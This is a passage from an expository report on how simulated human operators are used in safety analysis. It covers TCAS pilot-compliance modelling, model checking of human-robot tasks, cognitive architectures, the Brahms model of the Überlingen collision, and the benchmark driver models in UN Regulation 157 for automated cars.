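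The next step was to put this table into a simulation of 3,976,080 encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's traffic model, which contains many more dangerous encounters than the radar recordings do. The table applied only to encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory. These made up about 20% of encounters by weight but carried 88% of the risk without TCAS. Londner and Moss compared three models of the pilot:

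| Pilot model | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|
| Perfect compliance | 100% in every encounter |
| Average compliance | 66% in every encounter |
| Encounter-specific compliance | Taken from the lookup table, averaging 66% |

In all three models, pilots followed either all the advisories in an encounter or none, and those who complied responded with the standard delay and acceleration. The second and third models therefore differed only in how compliance was spread across encounters, but the third gave a risk ratio 21% higher than the second when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did. These increases are relative, so a risk ratio of 0.10 would become 0.121 or 0.111.

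### Why the average is not enough

Compliance tended to be lower in encounters where it would have done more good. Londner and Moss define the benefit of responding as the resulting reduction in the probability of a near mid-air collision. If that probability is 0.5 without a response and 0.1 with one, the benefit is 0.4. Their simulated pilots were noticeably less likely to respond when the benefit was above 0.66.

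The size of the error follows from a short calculation. For one responding pilot, let n be the risk in an encounter without TCAS, b the benefit of responding, and c the probability that the pilot responds. The risk in that encounter is n − cb. Writing E for the average over all encounters, weighted by how often they occur, the true risk is

E[n] − E[cb]

A simulation that gives every pilot the average compliance produces instead

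E[n] − E[c] × E[b]

Subtracting the second from the first gives

true risk − simulated risk = −(E[cb] − E[c] × E[b]) = −Cov(c, b)

If a simulation uses the average probability that pilots respond, the true risk minus the simulated risk equals minus the covariance between the probability and the benefit of responding. The simulation therefore understates the risk if pilots respond less when it matters more, and overstates it if they respond more. The average gives the right risk only if the probability and the benefit are uncorrelated.

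Suppose there are two equally common types of encounter, and that responding removes all the risk, so that b equals n.

| | Mild encounter | Dangerous encounter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without TCAS | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Compliance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| True risk | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
| Risk with average compliance everywhere | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.105 |

The covariance is 0.195 − 0.7 × 0.35 = −0.05, so the simulation underestimates the risk by 0.05. The true risk is almost 50% higher than the simulated risk, even though the simulation has the correct average for compliance and every other quantity.

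With TCAS on both aircraft, the risk also depends on how often both pilots ignore their advisories in the same encounter, which the average compliance rate doesn't determine either. The 17% calculated earlier could be wrong because it assumed that the two pilots act independently and that all encounters are alike.

A single compliance rate could reproduce the true risk in the example if it were the average weighted by benefit, E[cb] / E[b], which is about 0.56. But an analyst cannot find this rate by counting how many advisories pilots follow. It also applies only to one version of the collision avoidance software, because a new version that issues different advisories changes the benefits and probably the compliance.

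### From ordinary encounters to critical ones

The covariance argument is algebraic and holds for any such system. The figures of 21% and 11% are less certain, because Londner and Moss estimated pilot compliance from ordinary encounters and applied the estimates to critical ones. They had little choice, since radar records contain very few encounters in which TCAS was needed to prevent a near collision.

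They checked where the two sets differed and found a problem in the encounters with the largest benefits. In the simulation, these typically involved two aircraft flying level and head-on towards each other, and the lookup table gave them a low probability of compliance. But some of the real encounters in the same rows of the table were routine procedures, such as departures on parallel paths, in which the pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the advisory. Neither the radar data nor the simulation recorded whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight. Where the table had no real encounters, it used a default compliance of 50%.

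Pilots who meet an aircraft head-on may well comply more often than the table predicts. If so, the 21% is too high, and if the difference is large enough, the true figure would be negative.

A small amount of European evidence fits the idea that pilots comply less often when compliance matters more. Michalski and Drozdowski separately analyzed close encounters, in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. By their second method, pilots made no measurable response to 26 of the 38 climb and descend advisories in this group, compared with 63 of 270 such advisories overall. The 17 pilots who did not respond to a climb advisory passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 297 feet, and the two who followed one passed at an average of 625 feet. However, pilots who climb away from the other aircraft are less likely to end up in the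 close group, and some of those who did not respond may have been watching the other aircraft through the window.

### Choosing between designs

An error in the pilot model can also lead engineers to choose the wrong design. Londner and Moss give the example of software that can tell the pilot either to climb or to descend. Suppose a climb would remove 90% of the risk and a descent 80%. Climbing looks better in a simulation that assumes perfect compliance, or the same rate of compliance with both advisories. But if pilots follow 58% of climb advisories and 69% of descend advisories, as in the American data, the climb advisory removes 52% of the risk on average and the descend advisory 55%.

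Assuming average pilot compliance can also bias a regulator's comparison of two complete systems, such as TCAS and its successor ACAS X. If one system tends to issue advisories that pilots ignore in dangerous encounters and the other doesn't, the simulation will unfairly favour the first. For ACAS X, researchers have also produced proofs that allow for a range of pilot responses.

Manufacturers can also try to reduce reliance on the pilot by automating the response. In *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, Airbus promotes a function that lets the autopilot fly TCAS advisories. Pritchett and Fleming tested automatic responses in their simulator and found that full compliance rose overall, but compliance fell sharply for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

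## Computer models of operators in formal proofs and work simulations

The simulated pilots in the TCAS studies made one choice per encounter, to follow the advisories or ignore them. In other tasks, the danger comes from the order of many small actions, or from what the operator believes at the time. Analysts model these operators in more detail, then either search every sequence of events the model allows or simulate the work as it unfolds. The detail can expose problems that a single compliance rate would hide, but it also adds assumptions about people, and often nobody has compared these with real operators.

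### Model checking with an operator

*Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* lists four parts of a formal analysis of people and machines: the machine, the user's tasks, the interface, and the user's understanding of the machine. The interface and the user's understanding are separate from the machine because an interface usually groups the machine's many internal states into a few displayed modes, and the user may misunderstand even those.

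The analysis then goes as follows:

1. The analyst describes the machine as an automaton, which is a set of states with transitions between them. Some transitions need an action by the operator and others happen automatically.
2. The analyst describes the operator in the same way and joins the two automata, so that each state of the combined system records where both of them are.
3. The analyst writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, never, or before something else.
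4. Starting from the initial state, the model checker follows every transition, and every transition from the states it reaches, until it finds no new ones.
5. If a state violates the property, the model checker prints the path that led there, called a counterexample. If no state does, the property holds for everything the model allows.

Simulation only samples the possible paths, so no number of runs can establish as much as an exhaustive search. But the computation needed for such a search grows quickly with the size of the model. Ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion combined states, so analysts have a strong reason to keep the human model small.

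### Task models and one omitted step

The usual small model is a task model. In the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a notation by Bolton and colleagues, the analyst divides a task into activities, sub-activities and finally single actions. Task models by definition describe how to do the task correctly (Askarpour, 2020, *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*), so the analyst has to add the operator's mistakes.

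In an invented example, a worker clears jammed parts from a robot's cell. One button pauses the robot if it is moving and restarts it if it is paused. The worker presses the button, reaches in, pulls their hand out, and presses the button again. The safety property is that the robot never moves while the hand is inside.

A state consists of the robot (moving or paused), the hand (in or out) and the worker's next step, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 conceivable states. The search reaches only four of them:

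| Robot | Hand | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Out | Press the button |
| Paused | Out | Reach in |
| Paused | In | Withdraw the hand |
| Paused | Out | Press the button again |

The last step returns the system to the first state. The hand is inside in only one of the four states, and the robot is paused in that state, so the model checker has proved the property.

Now let the worker skip one step, once, and otherwise carry on as before.

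| Omitted step | What follows | Property |
|---|---|---|
| First press | The worker reaches in while the robot is moving | Fails |
| Reaching in | The robot pauses and restarts with the hand outside | Holds |
| Withdrawing the hand | The second press restarts the robot with the hand inside | Fails |
| Second press | The robot stays paused. At the next jam, the first press starts it and the worker reaches in | Fails |

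An analyst could easily miss the last failure, because the omission does no harm until the next jam. The human model may be too pessimistic here, since a real worker might well notice that the robot had already stopped, but the modelled worker never looks. Separate pause and restart buttons would remove this counterexample but not the other two. A reliable sensor that stops the robot whenever something is inside the cell would remove all three, whatever the worker does.

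Askarpour describes Hollnagel's classification of eight simple kinds of erroneous action: omitting an action, repeating an action, reversing the order, acting too early, acting too late, replacing an action, and two kinds of inserted action. If each kind can occur at any step of a 20-step task, there are 160 ways to make one error and 12,160 ways to make errors at two different steps. Many of the resulting counterexamples will be far-fetched. Askarpour reports that adding such errors by hand produced too many false results, and suggests giving each kind of error a probability.

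The probabilities in these models can come from expert judgement or from data. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of a pharmacy's procedures in which researchers converted experts' estimates of working conditions into rates of human error. In another study, of insulin pumps, researchers extracted patients' patterns of behaviour from clinical data. The second approach ties the model more closely to what people do, but only for the patients in the data.

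### A handover with a perfect partner

An operator model can leave out more than mistakes. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that hands an object to a person. The robot lets go only after its sensors indicate that the person is looking in the right direction, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on the object. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed.

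The first formal model of the handover included a person who always looked, held and pulled correctly. A probabilistic model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995% for this model. A simulation that ran the robot's real control code gave 80%, mainly because the simulated robot dropped the object too often. Ten volunteers then tried the real robot ten times each, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded, so the robot failed the requirement that the formal model had met.

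The robot lost its grip in two of the 12 failures and lost track of the object's position in three. In the other seven, the pressure sensor did not detect the person's pull, which the researchers attributed to people pulling more gently than in the other trials. None of these people made an error in Hollnagel's sense, since they did every step in the right order.

The researchers first tried to correct the formal model by putting in the sensors' measured failure rates, including 7.1% for pressure. The calculated success rate stayed above 99.999% because the model let each sensor take new, independent readings until one was right. At 7.1% per reading, the chance of missing a pull three times in a row is 0.071³, or about 0.0004. But someone who pulls gently probably keeps pulling gently, so the later readings fail for the same reason as the first. When the researchers allowed each sensor only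 one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the grip failures lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a software crash that had appeared once in 500 simulated runs lowered it to 88.0%.

That matches the experiment, but the match is weak evidence for the model. The last figure is simply the product of four success rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three come from the same 100 handovers that the result is supposed to match. Most of the volunteers worked or studied in robotics, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. A real test would use new volunteers who had not practised. The simulation did reveal something new, because the crash had not occurred with any of the volunteers.

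### Cognitive architectures

Unlike task models, cognitive architectures include mechanisms that would make a person hesitate or forget. The modeller adds the knowledge needed for a particular job. ACT-R, one of the best known architectures, separates declarative memory, which holds facts, from procedural memory, which holds rules for using them. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes how researchers test such models by giving people and the model the same experiment and comparing the results.

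ACT-R's account of recall shows how an error inside the architecture reaches a safety claim. Each fact in memory has an activation A, which is higher if the person has used the fact often or recently. The time needed to retrieve it is

T = F·exp(−A)

where F is a scaling constant. If the model's activation is too high by an amount δ, the predicted time is

F·exp(−(A + δ)) = T·exp(−δ)

Overestimating activation by 1 therefore makes the predicted time too short by a factor of e (about 2.7), whatever the value of F. A pilot who needs 3 seconds to recall the first item of an emergency checklist needs only 1.1 seconds in the model. If the property requires recall within 2 seconds, the model checker will prove that it holds for the modelled pilot, even though the real pilot is too slow.

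An error of that size is easy to make. For a fact used only once, a time t ago, ACT-R's usual setting gives A = −0.5 ln t, apart from a constant. The activation is then 1 too high if the model's value of t is too small by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), for example 25 days instead of six months. ACT-R also has a threshold below which retrieval fails, so the same mistake can let the modelled pilot recall a fact that the real pilot cannot.

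Model checkers cannot read ACT-R or Soar models directly. Askarpour describes translating them as slow work that needs specialist training, and the models need simplifying first or the search becomes too large. Existing translations tend to be specific to the case they were made for. Soar also performs one operation at a time, so it cannot represent a person who signals to a robot while walking towards it.

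In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues automated the translation for Soar. Their Soar copilot for short city flights warns the pilot when a position sensor seems unreliable and recommends another. The translator takes the if-then rules that make up a Soar program and turns each rule's conditions into conditions on a transition, and its actions into changes of variables, in a form that the model checker nuXmv can search. An earlier framework had translated Soar for another model checker, Uppaal, and other researchers had translated ACT-R for Uppaal by hand.

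The Soar program here stands in for a copilot, and the human pilot has a much simpler model. A separate tool proved nine properties of the team, assuming both members meet their requirements. The pilot's main requirement is to answer every warning about a sensor, which is also one of the nine properties, so the proof assumes that property from the start. The researchers left pilots who answer late or not at all to future work, although overloaded pilots presumably need a copilot most.

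Building the models was still useful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors they found, five of them in the copilot's design, including a missing response when the pilot disagreed with it. Two were in the translation. One of those gave some variables the wrong type, and the researchers noticed it because properties were proved immediately, including ones that should have failed.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) starts with a cognitive model of the human operator, from which a program learns a smaller automaton. A second program uses the automaton to build a controller that sets the level of automation. Simulating the automaton and controller together produces counterexamples for correcting both. These corrections bring the automaton closer to the cognitive model, but if the cognitive model simulates recall 2.7 times too fast, the corrected automaton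 will too.

### How researchers had validated pilot models

In a review for the FAA, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling and Evaluating Pilot Performance in NextGen*, looked at 187 publications on computer models of pilots. They counted a model as validated if somebody had shown that it matched real behaviour under at least some conditions. Many models predict several things, so the review has 231 entries, and 101 of them had some validation. The authors examined five areas more closely and asked whether the validation included numbers:

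| What the model predicts | Any validation | Numerical validation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot error | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Workload and multitasking | 14 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| Situation awareness | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Interaction with automation | 8 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Total | 37 of 93 | 17 of 93 |

More of the models of vision and manual control had been validated, about two thirds. None of the seven models of communication had any validation. What counted as "some validation" could also be weak. In one group of studies of pilot error, students used a checklist method to predict errors during an automatic landing, and the researchers compared their predictions with those of expert pilots. The students predicted about 75% of the errors that the experts predicted, but nobody flew the landing, so the studies could not show which errors pilots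 make in practice.

Wickens and colleagues blame the lack of validation mainly on practical problems. Modellers run out of money before the validation stage, and pilots and simulators are hard to get. They also suspect that some researchers publish only the comparisons that come out well. They stress that an unvalidated model may still be accurate. They also stress that all the major architectures had received considerable validation, which they think lends support to new models built on them. This argument seems fair for general mechanisms like memory, but it is weaker for the job knowledge that a modeller adds for each new cockpit.

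They prefer to measure the correlation between predicted and observed performance across conditions, such as old and new procedures. This suits a designer who wants to know which procedure is faster, but it can miss the ACT-R error described above. If a model's predicted times are all too short by a factor of 2.7, they still correlate perfectly with the real times. A safety claim usually depends on the actual number of seconds, so it requires comparing the predicted and real times directly.

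The missing data can be the main source of uncertainty in a risk estimate. The review describes a Dutch simulation of runway collisions in which uncertainty about pilot performance contributed most to the uncertainty in the result. Its developers had checked the mathematics but could hardly compare the output with real collisions because those are so rare.

### Beliefs and activities in Brahms

Accidents often involve several people who know different things. In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues criticised EOFM for handling only one operator and for leaving out beliefs and probabilities. They used Brahms, a language for simulating work practice.

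Clancey (2014), in *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems*, explains that a task model has an entry such as "determine the altitude", while a Brahms model has a person who moves to a display, reads it, and concludes that something is wrong, with each step taking time and happening in a particular place.

Brahms keeps facts about the simulated world separate from each person's beliefs, so a controller can believe that a warning system works when it doesn't. Rules called workframes make a person start a set of activities, often with priorities, when they hold certain beliefs. Other rules, called thoughtframes, derive new beliefs from old ones. Each activity lasts for a fixed time or a random time between a minimum and a maximum, and a person can interrupt an activity and return to it later.

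For example, a simulated controller who needs to hand over an arriving aircraft tries to phone the airport. If the call fails, he asks an assistant for another number, which takes about three minutes. If that number fails too, they spend about 30 seconds discussing what else to do. As a last resort, he asks the pilots by radio to contact the tower themselves. The official procedure might call all of this "hand over the flight", but while the controller is doing it at one workstation, he is not watching the radar at another.

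### The Überlingen collision

Rungta and colleagues modelled a real accident. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. By their account, only one controller was on duty in the Zurich control centre because the other was resting, as was accepted practice on quiet nights. Maintenance had degraded the radar system and cut off the phones, so neighbouring centres couldn't warn him. He was also busy with a late Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen.

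When the controller noticed the conflict, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

According to Rungta and colleagues, the rules gave TCAS priority over the controller. They argue that TCAS was certified as if it flew the aircraft itself, but it gives instructions to a pilot, who may have just received a different instruction from the controller.

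The Brahms model includes both crews, the controllers, the aircraft, the workstations, the phones and the warning systems. Its builders modelled normal work first, so that they could switch off a phone line or remove a controller and see what changed. They then recreated the conditions of that night and ran the simulation ten times, with only the durations of activities varying. They counted a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a collision.

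| Runs | When the controller intervened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Before the TCAS traffic alert | TCAS detected the Tupolev's descent and told the Boeing to climb |
| 9 | Between the alert and the advisory; the Tupolev began descending 5 seconds before the advisory | Missed by more than 200 feet |
| 5, 8 | Between the alert and the advisory; the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot just as the advisory came | Collision |
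| 4, 7 | Between the alert and the advisory; the Tupolev began descending 4 or 5 seconds after the advisory | Missed by just over 100 feet |
| 6, 10 | About 10 seconds after the advisory | The Tupolev flew level and the Boeing passed more than 600 feet away |

In the simulation, a difference of a few seconds determined whether the aircraft collided. Clancey writes that none of the Brahms models of the previous two decades had been so sensitive to timing. The controller's help was most dangerous when it came just before the TCAS advisory, because the crew had already started to follow his instructions and TCAS had no information about them.

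Ten random runs can easily miss rare sequences, so Rungta and colleagues altered the Brahms simulator to work through combinations of durations systematically. Each run took about 15 minutes, and they estimated that covering every possibility would take weeks, so they tried only the minimum, median and maximum duration of each activity. About a third of the resulting sequences ended in a collision.

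In all ten earlier runs, the controller finished handing over the late Airbus after the TCAS advisory, whereas in the actual accident he had finished before the traffic alert. The systematic search found sequences with the real order, including some in which the aircraft still collided and others in which the controller resolved the conflict in time. Rungta and colleagues concluded that the late Airbus could make matters worse but was not the only cause.

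The search gave extreme durations the same weight as typical ones, so the figure of one third is not a probability of collision. The search was also not exhaustive in the usual sense of model checking. Some activities have durations that vary by hundreds of seconds, and the dangerous window was only a few seconds wide, so a search that tries three values can miss it. Finding no collisions would therefore not have proved that none were possible.

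### A model fitted to one accident

Clancey argues that building such a model reveals interactions that accident reports leave out or struggle to describe. The Überlingen model supports this claim. A task model represents the procedure "follow TCAS" as a single step, whereas in Brahms the advisory reaches a crew already descending on someone else's orders. The model also simulates what happens when an automatic warning that people have come to rely on is missing.

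The obvious objection to the model is that Rungta and colleagues knew how the accident had ended when they built it. They took the aircraft's paths in the emergency descent from the accident records, which they say guaranteed a collision once the timing matched. Other parts of the model were guesses. In runs 6 and 10, the simulated Tupolev pilots ignored the advisory and flew level, so the aircraft missed each other, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what the real pilots would have done if the controller had stayed silent. The model also contained no random human errors, since each change of belief happened with certainty.

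One plausible example is enough to show that a work system allows a dangerous sequence of events, and people who do the job can judge whether it could happen. The Überlingen model is good evidence of that kind. But to show that a changed system is safe, the model would have to include every important way people might behave, and reproducing one known accident is little evidence that it does. A fairer test would be to apply the model, with its rules unchanged, to incidents its builders had not used.

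The modellers knew about the problem. The full technical report, *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013), has a section on the information they lacked to validate the model, and a case study of a "validity failure" in an earlier Brahms model.

### Recent work on robots

Researchers who verify robots represent people in several ways. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) reports that many methods treat a person as one more source of change in the robot's surroundings. Others model the person as a collaborator, as an agent with uncertain behaviour, or as an opponent who takes the worst possible action. Some use no human model and rely on feedback from the person.

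*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an assembly cell where a robot waits for a worker's gestures before it moves. The engineers check that the robot avoids collisions for every admissible sequence of gestures. If the real cell behaves differently in trials, they revise the human model, the rules of interaction or the time limits, and repeat until nothing needs changing. This procedure can correct only the errors that the trials reveal, so the proof does not cover a gesture that is missing from the admissible list and that no worker makes during the trials.

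Timing also remains hard to model. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025), engineers verified a farm robot that works near people. They had difficulty representing a person and a robot who each act in their own time, because their model checker runs everything on one shared clock. The Überlingen runs suggest that such timing details can determine the outcome.

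Assumptions can also enter before anyone builds a model, when engineers write down what the system must do. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 plain-English safety requirements for a robot that helps people dress, many of them from an analysis of human error, and rewrote them as 117 formal ones. They needed a number wherever the English said "timely", and an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory supplied it. In one requirement, "timely" became 30 seconds. Much the same happened to the "immediate" reaction of the 737 MAX's pilots, but the dressing-robot researchers recorded who chose the number and why.

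Writing the requirements formally exposed gaps in the English versions. An automatic check for contradictions found that several groups of requirements could not be met from the first moment, because nobody had stated what the robot and the person were doing when the task began. It also found a conflict over when the robot should confirm a spoken command. However, the check ignores probabilities, which some of the requirements depend on. The robot must detect potential collisions with the user with "a high level of accuracy". Drawing on experience, the expert set this as a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot could meet the requirement and still miss one potential collision in ten.

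## Driver models as the safety standard for automated cars

The simulated pilots, workers and controllers described so far act inside the system. Regulators of automated cars also use a simulated driver as a standard, and the car must avoid any crash this driver avoids.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a safety standard for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the person in the driver's seat. These systems may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. They must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex uses a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to distinguish preventable collisions from unpreventable ones.

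### Fixed rules and simulated drivers

Some of the regulation's requirements need no model of a driver. One concerns cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. The system has to avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and, when its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the line,

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

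Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by v. Multiplying both sides by v turns the right-hand side into the stopping distance of a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay. At a closing speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), this distance is 24 metres.

In the original 2021 text, which Lexploria reproduces, the human standard applies to conditions that the fixed rules leave out. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how engineers apply such a standard:

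1. They use traffic data to decide which speeds, gaps and movements are reasonably foreseeable.
2. They draw specific scenarios from those ranges.
3. They run the simulated driver through each scenario and record where it crashes.
4. They run the automated car through the same scenarios and compare.

The regulation offers two simulated drivers for the third step, as guidance. The clause that introduces them doesn't rank them.

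### The first model

In a cut-in, the first simulated driver follows four rules:

- The driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane, since cars normally wander that much.
- Once the other car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
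- The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

The driver cannot steer or slow down gently.

Suppose a car 30 metres ahead leaves its wandering zone and moves into the lane at a constant forward speed, with a closing speed of 15 m/s. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by 8.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 12.7 m/s. Bringing the closing speed to zero takes another 10.6 metres, so the driver needs about 19.2 metres in all.

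| Reaction time | Gap lost before braking | Gap left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 seconds (first model) | 17.25 m | 12.75 m | Crash at about 10 m/s |
| 0.7 seconds | 10.5 m | 19.5 m | Avoided by 0.3 m |

The event is therefore unpreventable under the first model, although a modelled driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds could prevent it. At this closing speed, the slower driver needs a gap of at least 36.4 metres and the faster one 29.7 metres, so only the faster driver can prevent a collision at gaps in between. Each extra tenth of a second of assumed reaction time adds 1.5 metres to the required gap.

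The fixed rule may not settle such cases. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide and drifts sideways at 1 m/s, it takes about 0.8 seconds to get 0.3 metres over the line. By then the gap is about 18 metres, less than the 24 metres at which the rule starts to apply.

### The fuzzy model

The second simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is designed to anticipate danger. It first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving closer, and whether that car could enter the lane before the automated car has passed. It then checks the distance between the two cars along the road. If both checks indicate a risk, the model calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how far the situation falls short of careful, defensive driving, and the other measures how close it is to an unavoidable crash.

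These graded scores make the logic "fuzzy" and allow graded braking. While the second score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a first score of 0.5 gives 2 m/s². Once the second score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) argue for this design because earlier models allowed only two reactions, doing nothing or braking fully. Defensive drivers slow down gently to stay out of emergencies. A small reduction in speed shortens the stop considerably because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. In the example above, a driver who had already reduced the closing speed from 15 to 12 m/s would need 13 metres for the emergency stop instead of 19.2.

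Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation made many more scenarios preventable. They also compared four models on real traffic data, and the fuzzy model best distinguished preventable situations from unpreventable ones. They presented its inclusion in the regulation as a way to set higher safety standards for the first automated cars.

The case for the first model rests on experiments in which, according to Wang and colleagues, its Japanese developers measured how trained drivers make emergency stops. Wang and colleagues favour such data because drivers show their best performance in critical situations, while ordinary traffic shows only how they usually drive. Under the regulation, both models are also a minimum, since automated cars are expected to prevent some collisions that a human driver could not.

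### Replacing real drivers with the models

Mattas and colleagues had used recordings of everyday highway driving. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, found no published test of either model on crashes or near-crashes, so they ran one. Their data came from an American study that recorded the driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. They used 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver braked in time.

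Their method, counterfactual simulation, asks what would have happened with a different driver. It has four steps:

1. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, mainly from the video of a front-facing camera.
2. They found the moment when the real driver began to slow down, and replaced everything after it with a constant speed.
3. They let the simulated driver watch the event and take over as soon as it wanted to brake, whether that was before or after the real driver had reacted.
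4. The other car followed its recorded path throughout.

With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The two models produced these results:

| Compared with the real driver | First model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later without crashing | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |

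The four events in which the first model never braked were harmless. In three of them, the other car sped up and the time to collision stayed above 2 seconds.

In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways fast. The first model waits 1.15 seconds however abrupt the cut-in is. In that time, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 metres sideways, while a car swerving at 1.5 m/s moves 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane. Research on rear-end emergencies shows that real drivers react faster in more urgent situations, and Olleja and colleagues think the same holds for cut-ins. Of the real drivers, 63% had begun to slow down while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the first model did so in only 35% of events.

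The fuzzy model had the opposite problem of braking too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in ordinary traffic, where their model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane line. Early braking affects judgements about which crashes are preventable, so it matters even if the model's developers say they meant it only for those judgements and not for driving a car.

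### What each error does to an approval

A benchmark driver who reacts too late makes the test too easy. In the 30-metre example, a car that takes one second to react would crash. The first driver model also crashes, so the test classes the crash as unpreventable and does not count it against the car, even though a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds would have avoided it. A car that reacts within 0.35 seconds avoids the collision, so the error does not affect its result. A lenient benchmark therefore matters most for the weakest systems, which are the ones an approval test should catch.

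A benchmark driver that reacts too early can make the test too strict. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that first drifts slightly within its own lane, as cars do, and a second or two later swerves across the line. The fuzzy driver slows down at the drift and so avoids the crash. A careful human might ignore the drift and then be unable to stop in time. The regulation would then treat the crash as preventable by a human when it was not.

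A standard that is too strict can also cause problems, even though a manufacturer may well be able to build a car that watches every neighbouring vehicle more closely than a person can. If manufacturers meet the standard by making cars brake whenever the fuzzy model does, the cars will slow down for no reason that other drivers can see. Olleja and colleagues warn that this could annoy the occupants and endanger the traffic behind.

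### How far the results reach

The first model crashed in only three of the 24 events that would have ended in a crash without a reaction, so its crash rate is uncertain. If those events were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true crash rate in such events would be about 3% to 32%.

The sample was also not random. In a near-crash, the real driver by definition avoided a crash, so the comparison between three crashes and none favours the humans. This probably matters little, because only three of the 685 cut-ins and merges in the researchers' original search were crashes, and leaving them out removed few slow drivers. It may matter more that the data set identified many events by hard braking, which can miss drivers who failed to react, and that the researchers excluded events involving distraction. The second exclusion is reasonable, because a competent and careful driver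 should be paying attention. The drivers were also young, with 66% under 35, and inexperienced drivers tend to notice hazards later, so a model of a competent driver should do at least as well as they did.

The half-second gap may partly come from comparing a driver's first hesitation with the first model's full response. The researchers counted a real driver as reacting once the car slowed by 0.2 m/s², which can happen when someone lifts a foot off the accelerator, while the model's reaction starts with emergency braking. They also could not tell whether a driver had slowed down for some other reason. Neither problem affects the three crashes.

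The study covered only cut-ins on nearly straight roads where the driver braked instead of steering. The regulation also uses the models for a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and for one that changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle. The first model may do better when the car ahead brakes, because it doesn't have to infer whether a lane change has begun.

### Newer driver models

Olleja and colleagues suggest making both models respond to urgency, for example by using the other car's sideways speed or the time until it enters the lane. They also suggest basing the reaction on comfort zone boundaries, the points at which another vehicle is too close for the driver to feel comfortable. Researchers can measure these boundaries in experiments, but have so far proposed using them in a reference driver only for specific situations, such as overtaking a cyclist.

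Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, offers another candidate, a reference driver called NIEON who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. This driver expects other road users to behave in certain ways, and reacts as evidence builds up that they are not doing so. The driver reacts fast to a sudden swerve, because it quickly contradicts the expectation, but may not react to a slight drift. In principle, this addresses the faults of both UN models, but the benchmark then depends on what the modeller thinks a careful driver expects.

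### From published models to manufacturers' own

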